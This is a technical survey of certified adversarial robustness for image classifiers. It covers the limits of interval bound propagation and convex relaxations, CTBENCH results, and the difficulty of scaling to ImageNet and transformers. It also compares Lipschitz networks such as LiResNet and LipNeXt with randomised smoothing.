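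The proof of the central theorem considers a network's operations one by one. Addition shows most clearly how precision is lost. If two pairs of numbers have the same sum, the pair halfway between them also has that sum. IBP doesn't track which pairs can occur, so it has to include the halfway pair even when that pair can't occur.

The two results are compatible because the impossibility result concerns certifying one network at all radii up to the point where the regions touch. For any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99, the 2019 theorem guarantees a network that IBP can certify on all three points. Image classifiers also need to be robust only at a fixed radius, so the impossibility result would limit them only if the balls around differently labelled images touched.

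A stricter limit holds for networks with one hidden layer, even when the regions are far apart. For points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, IBP can't certify such a network at radius α on 2/α + 5 or more points (with 2/α rounded up). At radius 0.5, it fails on nine or more points. The output has to change direction at every point, so more points require more ReLUs, and many of these remain active to one end of the line. Their slopes largely cancel in the true output, but IBP adds up their absolute values, which makes the interval at the end point too wide. Deeper networks can avoid this by nesting ReLUs, so the limit doesn't apply to CNN7.

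### Do tighter relaxations remove the limits?

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies which functions with finitely many linear pieces a ReLU network can compute so that a relaxation gives the exact minimum and maximum on every box. In the table, "triangle" means keeping the full triangle around each unstable ReLU, the tightest relaxation that treats neurons one at a time. "Joint" means relaxing all the neurons of a layer together.

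| Functions | IBP | CROWN | Triangle | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, always rising or always falling | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One variable, convex | no | yes | yes | yes |
| One variable, any shape | no | left open | left open | yes |
| Several variables, even if rising and convex | no | no | no | – |

A rising function of one variable is a sum of steps like the one above. All the steps reach their minimum at the same end of the interval, so IBP loses no precision when it adds their bounds. CROWN can do better than IBP on convex functions such as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Between −1 and 1, this function ranges from 0 to 1, but IBP gives 0 to 2. CROWN's upper lines for the two neurons, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1. With 0 as the lower line for both neurons, CROWN gives the exact range.

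With several variables, exactness fails even for the maximum of two numbers, which a network can compute as

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

Suppose x and y both lie between 0 and 1, so their maximum is at most 1. A ReLU network can compute the maximum as y + ReLU(x − y). The triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by (x − y + 1)/2, so it allows a total of (x + y + 1)/2, which can be as high as 1.5. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for the maximum avoids this looseness on every box. The limit comes from building the maximum out of ReLUs. A built-in maximum unit would have exact interval bounds here, since its largest output occurs when both inputs are at their upper limits.

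Relaxing neurons together avoids the problem for networks with one hidden layer. A linear function has the same maximum on a set as on the smallest convex set containing it, so relaxing the inputs and all the neurons together gives exact bounds on the output. But computing those bounds is as hard as exact verification, which Sälzer and Lange showed to be hard even with one hidden layer. MN-BaB uses multi-neuron relaxations in its branch and bound, but the leading training methods still use plain intervals.

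These theorems require exact bounds on every box, but certifying a classifier requires only a positive lower bound on the margins in the balls around its images. A complete verifier can also split a ball when the bounds are too loose. The theorems therefore do not set an upper limit on certified accuracy. They do suggest that training with tighter relaxations would leave more networks to choose from, provided the optimisation succeeds. The CROWN results on small networks also indicate this.

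### Inside the CTBENCH networks

Mao and colleagues also examined what the networks trained in CTBENCH have in common, starting with how fragmented the loss is around a picture. Unstable neurons divide the ball around a picture into linear pieces, and many small pieces make it harder for an attack to find the worst point. The researchers estimated the share of unstable neurons by randomly altering each picture 50 times. Sampling can miss some unstable neurons, but for the certified networks the estimates were very close to the upper bounds from IBP.

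On MNIST, both adversarial and certified training produced far less fragmentation than ordinary training. Certified training produced the least at the radius used for training. This helps explain why a single gradient step is often a good enough attack in certified training. Training at a larger radius didn't always reduce fragmentation further.

Researchers had also suspected that certified networks waste capacity because so many of their neurons are inactive. An unaltered MNIST image activates 42.99% of the neurons in an ordinarily trained network. At a radius of 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than IBP but had higher standard and certified accuracy, so inactive neurons are not harmful in themselves. At a radius of 0.3, the two newer methods kept more neurons active than IBP and had higher standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, the adversarially trained networks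 did the same, but none of the certified methods did.

The shared failures described in the previous section also occur on MNIST. At a radius of 0.3, 452 of the 10,000 test images were not certified for any of the six networks. If the networks failed independently, there would be almost no such images. The pattern persisted with other architectures and verifiers. All six methods use IBP, so the shared failures could come from IBP rather than from the images themselves.

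### Why the gains stopped at 8/255

The most direct explanation for the stall is that IBP over-regularises the network. The CTBENCH network trained with IBP at 8/255 withstands attacks on 35.48% of the test images and has certificates for 35.28%. A better verifier could add at most 0.20 percentage points, so any larger gain would require a more robust network. Its standard accuracy is only 48.51%, while a PGD-trained CNN7 reaches 78.71%. A tightness near 1 and many inactive neurons would be expected if the restrictions left too little capacity for the task.

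At 8/255, relaxing the restrictions has recovered some standard accuracy but hardly any robustness. In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP has 54.28% standard accuracy, almost six points more than IBP, but its accuracy under attack is only half a point higher. COLT and IBP-R relax IBP much further, and their certified accuracy is lower than that of plain IBP on the same architecture. There was also less robustness to gain at this radius, where IBP's certified accuracy is only seven points below EDAC's accuracy under attack, compared with 16 points at 2/255. But the smaller gap can't be the whole explanation, because AD-CERT closed more than half of the gap at 2/255 and less than a tenth of it at 8/255.

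De Palma suspects that ReLU networks "may have fundamental limitations in this regime", because Lipschitz-based methods such as SortNet, which limit how fast a network's output can change, are ahead there. Neither the expressivity theorems nor the results of adversarial training support the strongest form of this conjecture. A sufficiently large ReLU network can come arbitrarily close to any continuous classifier while having nearly exact interval bounds, and EDAC's CNN7 withstands attacks on 42.48% of the images and may be robust on most of those. It is more plausible that ReLU networks of practical size are hard to train and verify at this radius. SortNet's lead is limited evidence even for that, because SortNet differs from CNN7 in its architecture, training and form of certificate as well as in its neurons.

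Accuracy and robustness may also conflict in the data. At radius 8/255, if two pictures with different labels differ by at most 16/255 in every pixel value, their balls overlap and no classifier can be robust on both. Even without overlap, accuracy and robustness can conflict if a class is easiest to recognise by faint patterns that an attacker can erase. Such conflicts may explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy too. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, EDAC has 78.95% standard accuracy, compared with 91.27% for ordinary training. Limited training data or network capacity could also cause this drop.

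But the data can't explain why certified accuracy stops at about 35%, because SortNet certifies more of the same images. They also can't easily explain the further fall in standard accuracy from EDAC to MTL-IBP, since EDAC's network also withstands more attacks. So of the 37 points of standard accuracy that MTL-IBP loses compared with ordinary training, at most about 12 seem to be due to robustness itself, and the other 25 appear only when the network also has to be verifiable.

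Over-regularisation is therefore the best explanation for most of the lost accuracy. It persists because at 8/255 nobody has found a way to relax the regularisation and still get more certificates. That would take either verifiers that can handle networks with loose interval bounds at this radius, or architectures that have tight bounds with weaker restrictions on their weights.

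## Why has this line not reached full-size ImageNet or large modern networks?

The largest benchmark in De Palma's 2026 comparison of certified training methods is ImageNet64, which has 64 by 64 pixel images. The usual ImageNet images are 224 by 224, about twelve times as many pixels, and the networks that classify them are usually much deeper than CNN7. One reason certified training has not reached this scale may be that interval bounds restrict the network's weights. Other possible reasons are the time that training and verification take, a shortage of training images, and layers such as attention that are hard to bound.

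### The record on ImageNet64

The main results at a radius of 1/255 are as follows, in percent.

| Method | Year | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2018 | 15.96 | 6.13 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2020 | 16.23 | 8.73 |
| SABR, re-tuned | 2023 | 20.33 | 12.39 |
| Exp-IBP | 2023 | 22.73 | 13.30 |
| CC-IBP, re-tuned | 2026 | 26.41 | 13.56 |
| CC-Dist | 2026 | 28.62 | 14.12 |

The last two rows are averages over six runs, and the others are single networks. More than half of the gain in certified accuracy came between 2020 and 2023. Since then certified accuracy has risen by less than a point, while standard accuracy has risen by almost six. Part of the rise in standard accuracy came from tuning: De Palma lowered CC-IBP's mixing weight α from 0.05 to 0.005, which improved both accuracies. The teacher in CC-Dist then added 2.2 points of standard and 0.6 points of certified accuracy, both more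 than the variation between runs would explain.

CC-Dist's certified accuracy is about twice as high on TinyImageNet as on ImageNet64, even though the resolution and radius are the same. Of the correctly classified images, 63% are certified on TinyImageNet and 49% on ImageNet64. TinyImageNet has a fifth as many classes, but the datasets also differ in their number of training images, so the number of classes may not explain the whole difference.

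A better verifier would recover only a small part of the shortfall. The CC-Dist networks withstand AutoAttack on 18.35% of the ImageNet64 images, so perfect verification could add at most 4.2 points to their certified accuracy. The adversarially trained teacher, also a CNN7, withstands it on 25.34%, so most of the shortfall arises in training. The teacher's standard accuracy is itself only 40.30%, compared with 51.16% for the Wide-ResNet that Gowal and colleagues trained without attacks in 2018.

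### Bounding a thousand classes at once

The number of classes was an early obstacle for methods that use linear bounds. CROWN-IBP substitutes backwards from each margin to the pixels, and an ImageNet64 picture has 999 margins, one for each rival class. At every layer, the method has to store a coefficient for each pair of neuron and rival class. The first layer of a CNN7 has 262,144 neurons on a 64 by 64 image, so it would need 262 million coefficients, or about a gigabyte of memory, per image.

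Xu and colleagues removed this obstacle in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) with a technique called loss fusion. They bound the loss directly instead of bounding each margin first. Cross-entropy equals log(1 + S), where

S = Σ exp(−mᵢ)

is a single number, however many rival classes there are. Each exponential curve lies below the straight line that joins its two ends, so replacing the curves with lines gives a linear upper bound on S. One backward substitution, instead of 999, then turns this into a bound in terms of the pixels.

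Suppose an image has two rival classes with margins m₁ = 1 + t and m₂ = 1 − t, where t varies between −1 and 1 over the ball. Each margin ranges from 0 to 2. Bounding them separately gives a lower bound of 0 for each, so the loss is at most log 3 ≈ 1.10. But the margins can't both be 0 at once. Between 0 and 2, exp(−m) lies on or below the line 1 − 0.432m. Adding the lines for both margins cancels t and bounds the sum of the two exponentials by about 1.14. The loss is therefore at most log 2.14 ≈ 0.76, which is also the true worst case.

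With loss fusion, training on linear bounds took only three to five times as long as ordinary training, even with many classes. Without it, Xu and colleagues could not scale these bounds to TinyImageNet. They believed theirs was the first certified defence based on linear relaxations to reach TinyImageNet and ImageNet64. Plain IBP had reached ImageNet64 two years earlier because it needs separate margins only in the last layer.

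Loss fusion does not always produce a better network. Kaulen and colleagues left it out when they trained CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 because the results were generally better without it. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, few enough to bound separately. The leading methods since SABR use plain intervals and don't need loss fusion. Going by De Palma's running times, CC-IBP took about 3.3 milliseconds per training image on TinyImageNet and 3.0 on ImageNet64, even though ImageNet64 has five times as many classes.

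### Wider and deeper networks

Widening CNN7 improves certified accuracy only a little. Mao and colleagues changed the width of every hidden layer and measured the following certified accuracies, in percent.

| Images and radius | Method | Half width | CNN7 | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | – | 55.85 | 56.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | – | 60.87 | 62.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | – | 62.84 | 63.28 |
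| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 18.76 | 19.46 | 19.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 20.54 | 21.21 | 21.36 |

Doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the number of weights between them, but widening the standard CNN7 raised certified accuracy by 0.15 to 1.16 points. Mao and colleagues describe gains of this size as comparable to several years of progress in training methods, which is fair for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On TinyImageNet, SABR gained 0.67 points from the first doubling and 0.15 from the second. If that pattern continues, width alone will not bring certified training near the accuracy of adversarial training.

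Larger images make depth the more pressing problem. The intervals widen as later layers combine information from larger areas. Higher resolution alone does not widen them, because a neuron in the first convolution has 27 inputs whatever the image size. In CNN7, a neuron in the last convolution depends on a patch of 15 by 15 pixels, which spans almost half the width of a CIFAR-10 image but only 7% of the width of a full-size ImageNet image. The fully connected layer has to combine information from all these patches. At 224 by 224, that layer would have 1.6 million inputs and 822 million weights, so a practical network needs more layers or coarser downsampling before it.

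Plain IBP has worked poorly in deeper networks, and its CIFAR-10 results peaked at seven layers. The best depth could differ for large images or for methods that also use adversarial attacks.

Kaulen and colleagues repeated their full search for the newer methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using CNN5, CNN9 and narrower and wider versions of CNN7. The wide CNN7 gave very good trade-offs throughout, but more than half of SABR's Pareto front came from the standard CNN7, and the fronts for MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP included a five-layer network. They name no nine-layer network on the combined fronts. They also stopped verification after 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured the smaller networks.

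Much deeper networks can at least be trained. Xu and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a DenseNet and a ResNeXt, and reported then state-of-the-art results. Shi and colleagues later found that their own Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt certified no more images than CNN7. In 2026 De Palma used the residual network PreActResNet18 for both teacher and student on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and CC-Dist reached 74.01% standard and 53.63% certified accuracy, compared with 73.40% and 52.88% for CC-IBP.

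These certified scores come from CROWN, because the branch-and-bound verifier that De Palma normally used did not support the architecture. They are close to the 54.57% that CROWN-IBP certified for CTBENCH's plain IBP network, although that network had lower standard accuracy. A complete verifier might certify considerably more. So the measurements show that residual networks can learn certifiable classifiers, but not that they do better than CNN7.

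### The cost of training

De Palma timed his methods on one RTX 8000 graphics card. The table gives these times in hours, and the verification times are estimates based on the first 500 images.

| Stage | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet64, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training CC-IBP | 4.4 | 4.4 | 14.6 | 86 |
| Training CC-Dist | 4.5 | 4.6 | 15.1 | 90 |
| Training the teacher | 0.6 | 0.6 | 9.6 | 30 |
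| Verifying CC-IBP | 20 | 1.7 | 45 | 217 |
| Verifying CC-Dist | 30 | 3.0 | 77 | 336 |

Training on ImageNet64 takes about six times as long as on TinyImageNet because the network processes about six times as many images. ImageNet64 has almost thirteen times as many training images, but De Palma trained on it for 80 epochs instead of 160.

The interval bounds themselves add little training time. On ImageNet64, an epoch takes about 1.1 hours for CC-IBP, which uses one attack step plus interval bounds, and about 1.0 hours for the teacher, which uses ten attack steps. CC-IBP takes longer overall because it trains for 80 epochs instead of the teacher's 30. Some of the extra epochs are used to raise the perturbation radius slowly enough for training to succeed.

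Finding good settings takes far more GPU time than a single run. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 trials for each method, which took 1,577 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,495 for SABR on newer, faster H100 cards. If the time grows with the number of images processed, the same search on ImageNet64 would take about 10,000 hours, or 14 months on one card. Kaulen and colleagues did not study ImageNet64, and De Palma left it out of his experiments with SABR and MTL-IBP because of the computation required.

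The ImageNet64 scores may therefore understate what these methods can achieve. On TinyImageNet, better settings raised SABR's certified accuracy by more than eight points, and the tenfold cut in CC-IBP's α suggests that earlier settings for ImageNet64 were also poor. No one knows how much a full search over settings would raise the ImageNet64 scores.

Training on many GPUs at once could also be a problem, because it usually means splitting a larger batch of images among them. In preliminary experiments, Kaulen and colleagues found that larger batches made certified training work less well. They still used batches of 512 instead of the usual 128 for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, to make better use of their hardware. They don't report how much worse the results were, so it is hard to tell whether the effect would matter at a larger scale.

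### The cost of verification

The first steps of verification take little time. De Palma first tries to certify each picture with IBP and CROWN, and runs an attack to find pictures that can't be certified at all. Only the undecided pictures go to branch and bound, for up to 600 seconds each. For that stage he combines all the margins into one number, their minimum, using the identity

min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b).

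Each use of this formula adds a ReLU, so combining 999 margins takes 998 ReLUs. To keep this extra network small on TinyImageNet and ImageNet64, the method leaves out every rival class that IBP or CROWN has already ruled out.

The 336 hours for CC-Dist on ImageNet64 cover 50,000 validation images, five times as many as in each of the other test sets. That is about 24 seconds per image, compared with 28 on TinyImageNet and 11 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The estimate is rough, because the first 500 ImageNet64 images had far fewer certificates than the rest. Low accuracy also keeps the total down, because the network misclassifies about 71% of the ImageNet64 images and those need no verification.

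These times depend more on the training method than on image size, because a method that relies less on interval bounds leaves more work for the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues, using a different verifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds, spent an average of 47 seconds per image on their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 7 seconds on IBP networks for the same setting. Their MTL-IBP networks for TinyImageNet, which has larger images, took 37 seconds. Their explanation is that branch and bound helps most on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while faster methods settle most of the provable images elsewhere.

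Longer time limits bring few extra certificates. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which reduced verification time by about 85% without changing the Pareto fronts. On TinyImageNet they needed a limit of 250 seconds, which reduced the time from 208 to 119 hours for MTL-IBP and from 888 to 445 hours for SABR. Certified accuracy fell slightly with the shorter limits. But if most undecided images are still undecided after ten times as long, faster hardware alone won't resolve them.

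Memory limits image size more directly. The verifier used by Kaulen and colleagues processes many branches in parallel. It could hold 1,024 branches of a CNN7 at once on CIFAR-10, and they set the number to 16 for TinyImageNet. At 224 by 224 pixels, each branch would contain roughly twelve times as many neurons as on TinyImageNet.

The number of branches could grow even more. CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs on a CIFAR-10 image and would have more than 11 million on a full-size ImageNet image. Mao and colleagues estimate that about 1% of neurons are unstable in typical certified networks. At that rate, the number of unstable neurons would rise from about 2,300 to about 112,000, and each one can double the number of cases. Verifiers avoid most of these cases by using good bounds, so the real increase could be much smaller, but it can't be inferred from results on 64 by 64 images.

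### Would more training images help?

In 2024, Altstidl and colleagues studied how certified robustness scales when generated images supplement the real ones. According to De Palma, the extra images improved Lipschitz networks, including SortNet, which already led on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. He left generated data out of his own experiments, so his results don't show how much CC-IBP or CC-Dist would gain.

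More data mainly helps a network that fits its training images much better than new ones. The settings in De Palma's experiments give an indirect sign of where that happens. The penalty on large weights, which discourages such overfitting, had these strengths for CC-IBP:

| Images and radius | Training images | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 50,000 | 0.000003 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50,000 | 0 |
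| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 100,000 | 0.00005 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 1,281,167 | 0.00001 |

At 8/255 the network trained without a penalty. This is consistent with the view that interval bounds already restrict the network too much for it to fit even its training images. If so, more images of the same kind would do little for an IBP-based method. Extra data looks more promising for TinyImageNet, which has the strongest penalty and only 500 training images per class. ImageNet64 has about 1,280 per class and a penalty one fifth as strong. This evidence is weak because the penalty can also make a network easier to verify, and because De Palma took the CIFAR-10 values from earlier work.

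The validation experiment by Kaulen and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it changed the amount of training data and how settings were chosen at once. A direct test would be to train CC-IBP on increasingly large fractions of ImageNet64 and check whether certified accuracy was still rising at the full dataset.

### Attention, softmax and layer normalisation

Many modern networks are transformers, which differ from CNN7 in more than size. They multiply uncertain quantities by each other and divide by them, and interval arithmetic handles both operations badly. A layer of CNN7 instead multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights. Batch normalisation fits this pattern because it uses fixed averages after training, which makes it linear.

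Attention compares parts of the input, called tokens, by computing a score for each pair. The score is the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists of numbers, a query q and a key k, divided by the square root of their length. If both lists have 64 entries, each between 0.9 and 1.1, then each product lies between 0.81 and 1.21, and the score lies between 6.48 and 9.68. The next step takes the exponential of the score, so a 10% uncertainty in each entry lets the result vary by a factor of almost 25.

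That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If two tokens both have scores between −1 and 1, each weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88. Attention uses the weights to average the tokens' values, so if both values are 10, the average is always 10. But IBP bounds each weight separately, without requiring the weights to add up to 1. It allows both to be 0.12 or both to be 0.88, and so gives a range of 2.4 to 17.6 for the average.

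Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike batch normalisation, it computes both from the current input. Suppose a token has two features, one between 0.5 and 1.5 and the other between −1.5 and −0.5. The first feature's distance from the mean always equals the standard deviation, so its normalised value is always 1. But both quantities range from 0.5 to 1.5, and dividing one interval by the other gives a range from 0.33 to 3. If the features could vary by 0.9 in either direction instead of 0.5, the range would be 0.05 to 19. As the smallest possible standard deviation approaches zero, the upper limit grows without bound.

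Linear relaxations can give tighter bounds by keeping track of shared inputs. They can bound a product of two uncertain numbers between planes, but the gap between the planes and the product grows with the widths of both ranges multiplied together, so these bounds work best when the ranges are already narrow. A transformer repeats attention and normalisation in every block, so any looseness in one block's bounds widens the ranges that enter the products and quotients of the next.

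Xu and colleagues built software that automatically derives linear bounds of this kind for many types of whole networks. They used it to verify and train text models based on transformers and on LSTMs, an older recurrent design, so certified training can in principle be applied to transformers. But text consists of separate words, so a certificate for a text model has to cover a different set of changes from the pixel ball. Success on text is therefore weak evidence that certified training would work for image transformers.

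Even a small change to the usual network can make the best verifiers unusable. When De Palma replaced the ReLUs in CNN7 with the smooth tanh function, his branch-and-bound verifier could not handle the network, and he had to certify with CROWN alone. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist then certified 49.42% and CC-IBP 47.39%. The same problem would affect any transformer that a branch-and-bound verifier doesn't support, and the methods that mix attacks with intervals depend on such verifiers for many of their certificates.

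### How far would more computing power go?

Training on full-size ImageNet would be slow but not impractical. A convolution's computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so CC-IBP's 86 hours on ImageNet64 would become about 1,050 hours, or 44 days, on the same card. Eight cards could finish in under a week if they shared the work perfectly. IBP alone could then test all 50,000 validation images in a small fraction of that time. The training estimate assumes a network like CNN7 with a smaller fully connected layer, 80 epochs, and no hyperparameter tuning.

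Training time therefore seems an unlikely reason for stopping at 64 by 64 pixels. Low expected accuracy is a better explanation. Certified accuracy on ImageNet64 is about 14%, so researchers have little reason to expect a useful classifier at full size. They have much more reason to work on smaller datasets, where experiments take less time and they can compare their results with those of other groups.

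More computing power would directly remove the limits on tuning and allow more memory and more images in verification. It would help less with the number of branches, which can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, or with the restrictions that interval bounds place on the weights. Wider networks ease those restrictions, but so far each doubling of width has added only about a point or less. For transformers, the priority is tighter bounds on attention and normalisation.

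More computing power might help most by making it feasible to train with tighter bounds. CROWN with smoothing slightly outperformed MTL-IBP on the smaller CNN5 at a radius of 2/255, but it was too demanding to run on CNN7. With enough hardware, researchers could test whether that lead holds on CNN7 and on ImageNet64, where the radius is even smaller.

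## Have other kinds of certificate reached ImageNet?

Two other kinds of certificate have reached full-size ImageNet. Lipschitz certificates rely on a limit on how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes, and randomised smoothing takes a vote among the network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image. Both usually measure the attacker's change by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the IBP methods. Randomised smoothing's guarantee holds only with high probability.

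### From a speed limit to a safe radius

Suppose a margin m changes at most K times as fast as the picture:

|m(x′) − m(x)| ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖.

The margin then can't fall to zero until the picture has moved by m(x)/K, so that distance is a safe radius. The smallest such K is called the Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network with a known K can be certified on any picture with a single forward pass and no verifier.

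Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound on K. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so its constant is 1.

The two-neuron network has a margin of 1.2 at its centre, (1, 0). Each of its two weight layers stretches a vector by at most √2, so K is at most 2 and the safe ℓ2 radius is 1.2/2 = 0.6. This radius is exact, because the margin reaches zero at (0.4, 0). The true ℓ∞ radius is also 0.6, but each layer can double the largest change in any coordinate, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is only 1.2/4 = 0.3. IBP also certifies the point up to a radius of 0.3.

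The product of the layers' constants is exact in ℓ2 because the first layer stretches every direction equally. It is usually far too large when different layers stretch different directions. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, together they leave the input unchanged, but the product of their constants is 4. Ten such pairs give a product of about a million, which makes the certified radius about a million times too small.

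Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. They only rotate or reflect, so they preserve the length of every vector, and a stack of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. ReLUs would make the bound looser because they set negative values to zero. Many Lipschitz networks therefore use the absolute value or MinMax, which sorts the values of two neurons.

### LiResNet

Deep networks usually consist of residual blocks, which add their input back to their output: r(x) = x + g(x). The obvious bound on the Lipschitz constant of such a block is 1 plus the constant of g. This bound is exact only if x and g(x) point in the same direction, which rarely happens in high dimensions, and the error multiplies from block to block.

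*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) solved this by making g a single convolution. The whole block is then linear, and a standard numerical procedure can estimate its Lipschitz constant efficiently. The activations go between the blocks. On CIFAR-10, going from 6 to 18 blocks raised the certified accuracy of this design, LiResNet, from 65.5% to 66.6%. Ordinary residual networks stayed at about 60%, and a plain convolutional network failed to train at 18 blocks.

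They also changed the loss to handle many classes. The earlier loss penalized only the strongest rival class, and on TinyImageNet that class changed between epochs for over 30% of the images early in training. The new loss penalizes all rival classes at once.

LiResNet reached 45.6% standard accuracy on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, and 35.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Hu, Zou and colleagues knew of no earlier report of deterministic certificates on ImageNet. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute, compared with an estimated 336 hours for CC-Dist on the much smaller ImageNet64 images.

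### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to between one and two billion parameters. LiResNet limits its Lipschitz constant with a term in the loss, whereas LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices orthogonal throughout training. An ordinary gradient step would break orthogonality, so LipNeXt multiplies each matrix by a small rotation, exp(A), where A equals minus its own transpose. Computing exp(A) exactly would take too long, but the steps are so small that the first few terms of its power series are usually enough. After every epoch, LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

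The network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson proved that, when the picture wraps around at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the picture and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each of the four directions and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

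The table below gives ImageNet results in percent, with standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second in each cell. "Generated images" means that the training set also included images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | – |
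| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

(LiResNet has 86 million parameters according to its own paper, not 51 million.) At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher than LiResNet's, but LiResNet is the only earlier network in that column and is many times smaller. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt leads the best earlier network trained without generated images by 3.6 points, and the BRONet trained with them by only 0.5 points. LipNeXt's gains in standard accuracy are much larger, especially at radius 1, where its standard accuracy is more than double LiResNet's.

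Increasing the size of the network helps LipNeXt more than it has helped CNN7. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, doubling LipNeXt's width from 1,024 to 2,048 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 26.2%, and doubling the width again to 4,096 raised accuracy to 30.0%. Adding layers stopped helping at about 64.

Extra data also helped on CIFAR-10, where larger versions of LipNeXt began to overfit. Adding generated images to the training set raised the certified accuracy of a 256-million-parameter network from 73.2% to 79.2% at a radius of 36/255.

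Neither design uses attention. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output can change arbitrarily fast when the inputs are large enough. Hu, Zou and colleagues tried replacements that have one, but their best transformer variant certified 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.9% for LiResNet.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many such noisy copies, and returns the class with the most votes. If the winning class has probability p₁ on a noisy copy and the runner-up has p₂, the result can't change within the ℓ2 radius

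r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.16 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

The formula holds because a small change to the picture shifts all its noisy copies by the same small distance. The old and new distributions of copies largely overlap, so the vote can't change much, however erratic the classifier is.

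The probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them from a sample, typically of 10,000 or 100,000 noisy copies. It uses a bound that holds with 99.9% confidence, so a certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p₁ is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

Noise makes pictures harder to classify, so in 2022 Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), Lei, Berner and colleagues trained a single vision transformer, rRCM, to handle the noise and classify the picture in one pass. They first trained it to give similar internal representations to copies of a picture with different amounts of noise, then fine-tuned it on the labels separately for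 each noise level.

The table shows some of the strongest published results on ImageNet. The accuracies are in percent at the given ℓ2 radius, and the time is for certifying one picture on one graphics card.

| Method | Time | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, 2019 | 1 min 20 s | 67.0 | 56.0 | 43.0 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 25.0 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 3 min 52 s | 76.2 | 61.0 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 21.2 | 17.2 |
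| DensePure, 2022 | 52 min 20 s | 77.8 | 64.6 | 38.4 | 23.0 | 18.4 | 14.0 |
| rRCM, 10,000 copies | 6 s | 76.6 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 27.0 | 22.0 |
| rRCM, deeper network | 1 min 41 s | 77.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 |

At radius 1, the deeper rRCM certifies 51.2% of the pictures, more than twice LipNeXt's 22.4%. But LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and require one pass through the network. At 1 minute 41 seconds per picture, rRCM would take 58 days to certify the whole validation set on one GPU. Lei and colleagues used 500 pictures, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

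*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast by passing the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network. This guarantees the robustness of the original network only if the calculation also accounts for the approximation error.

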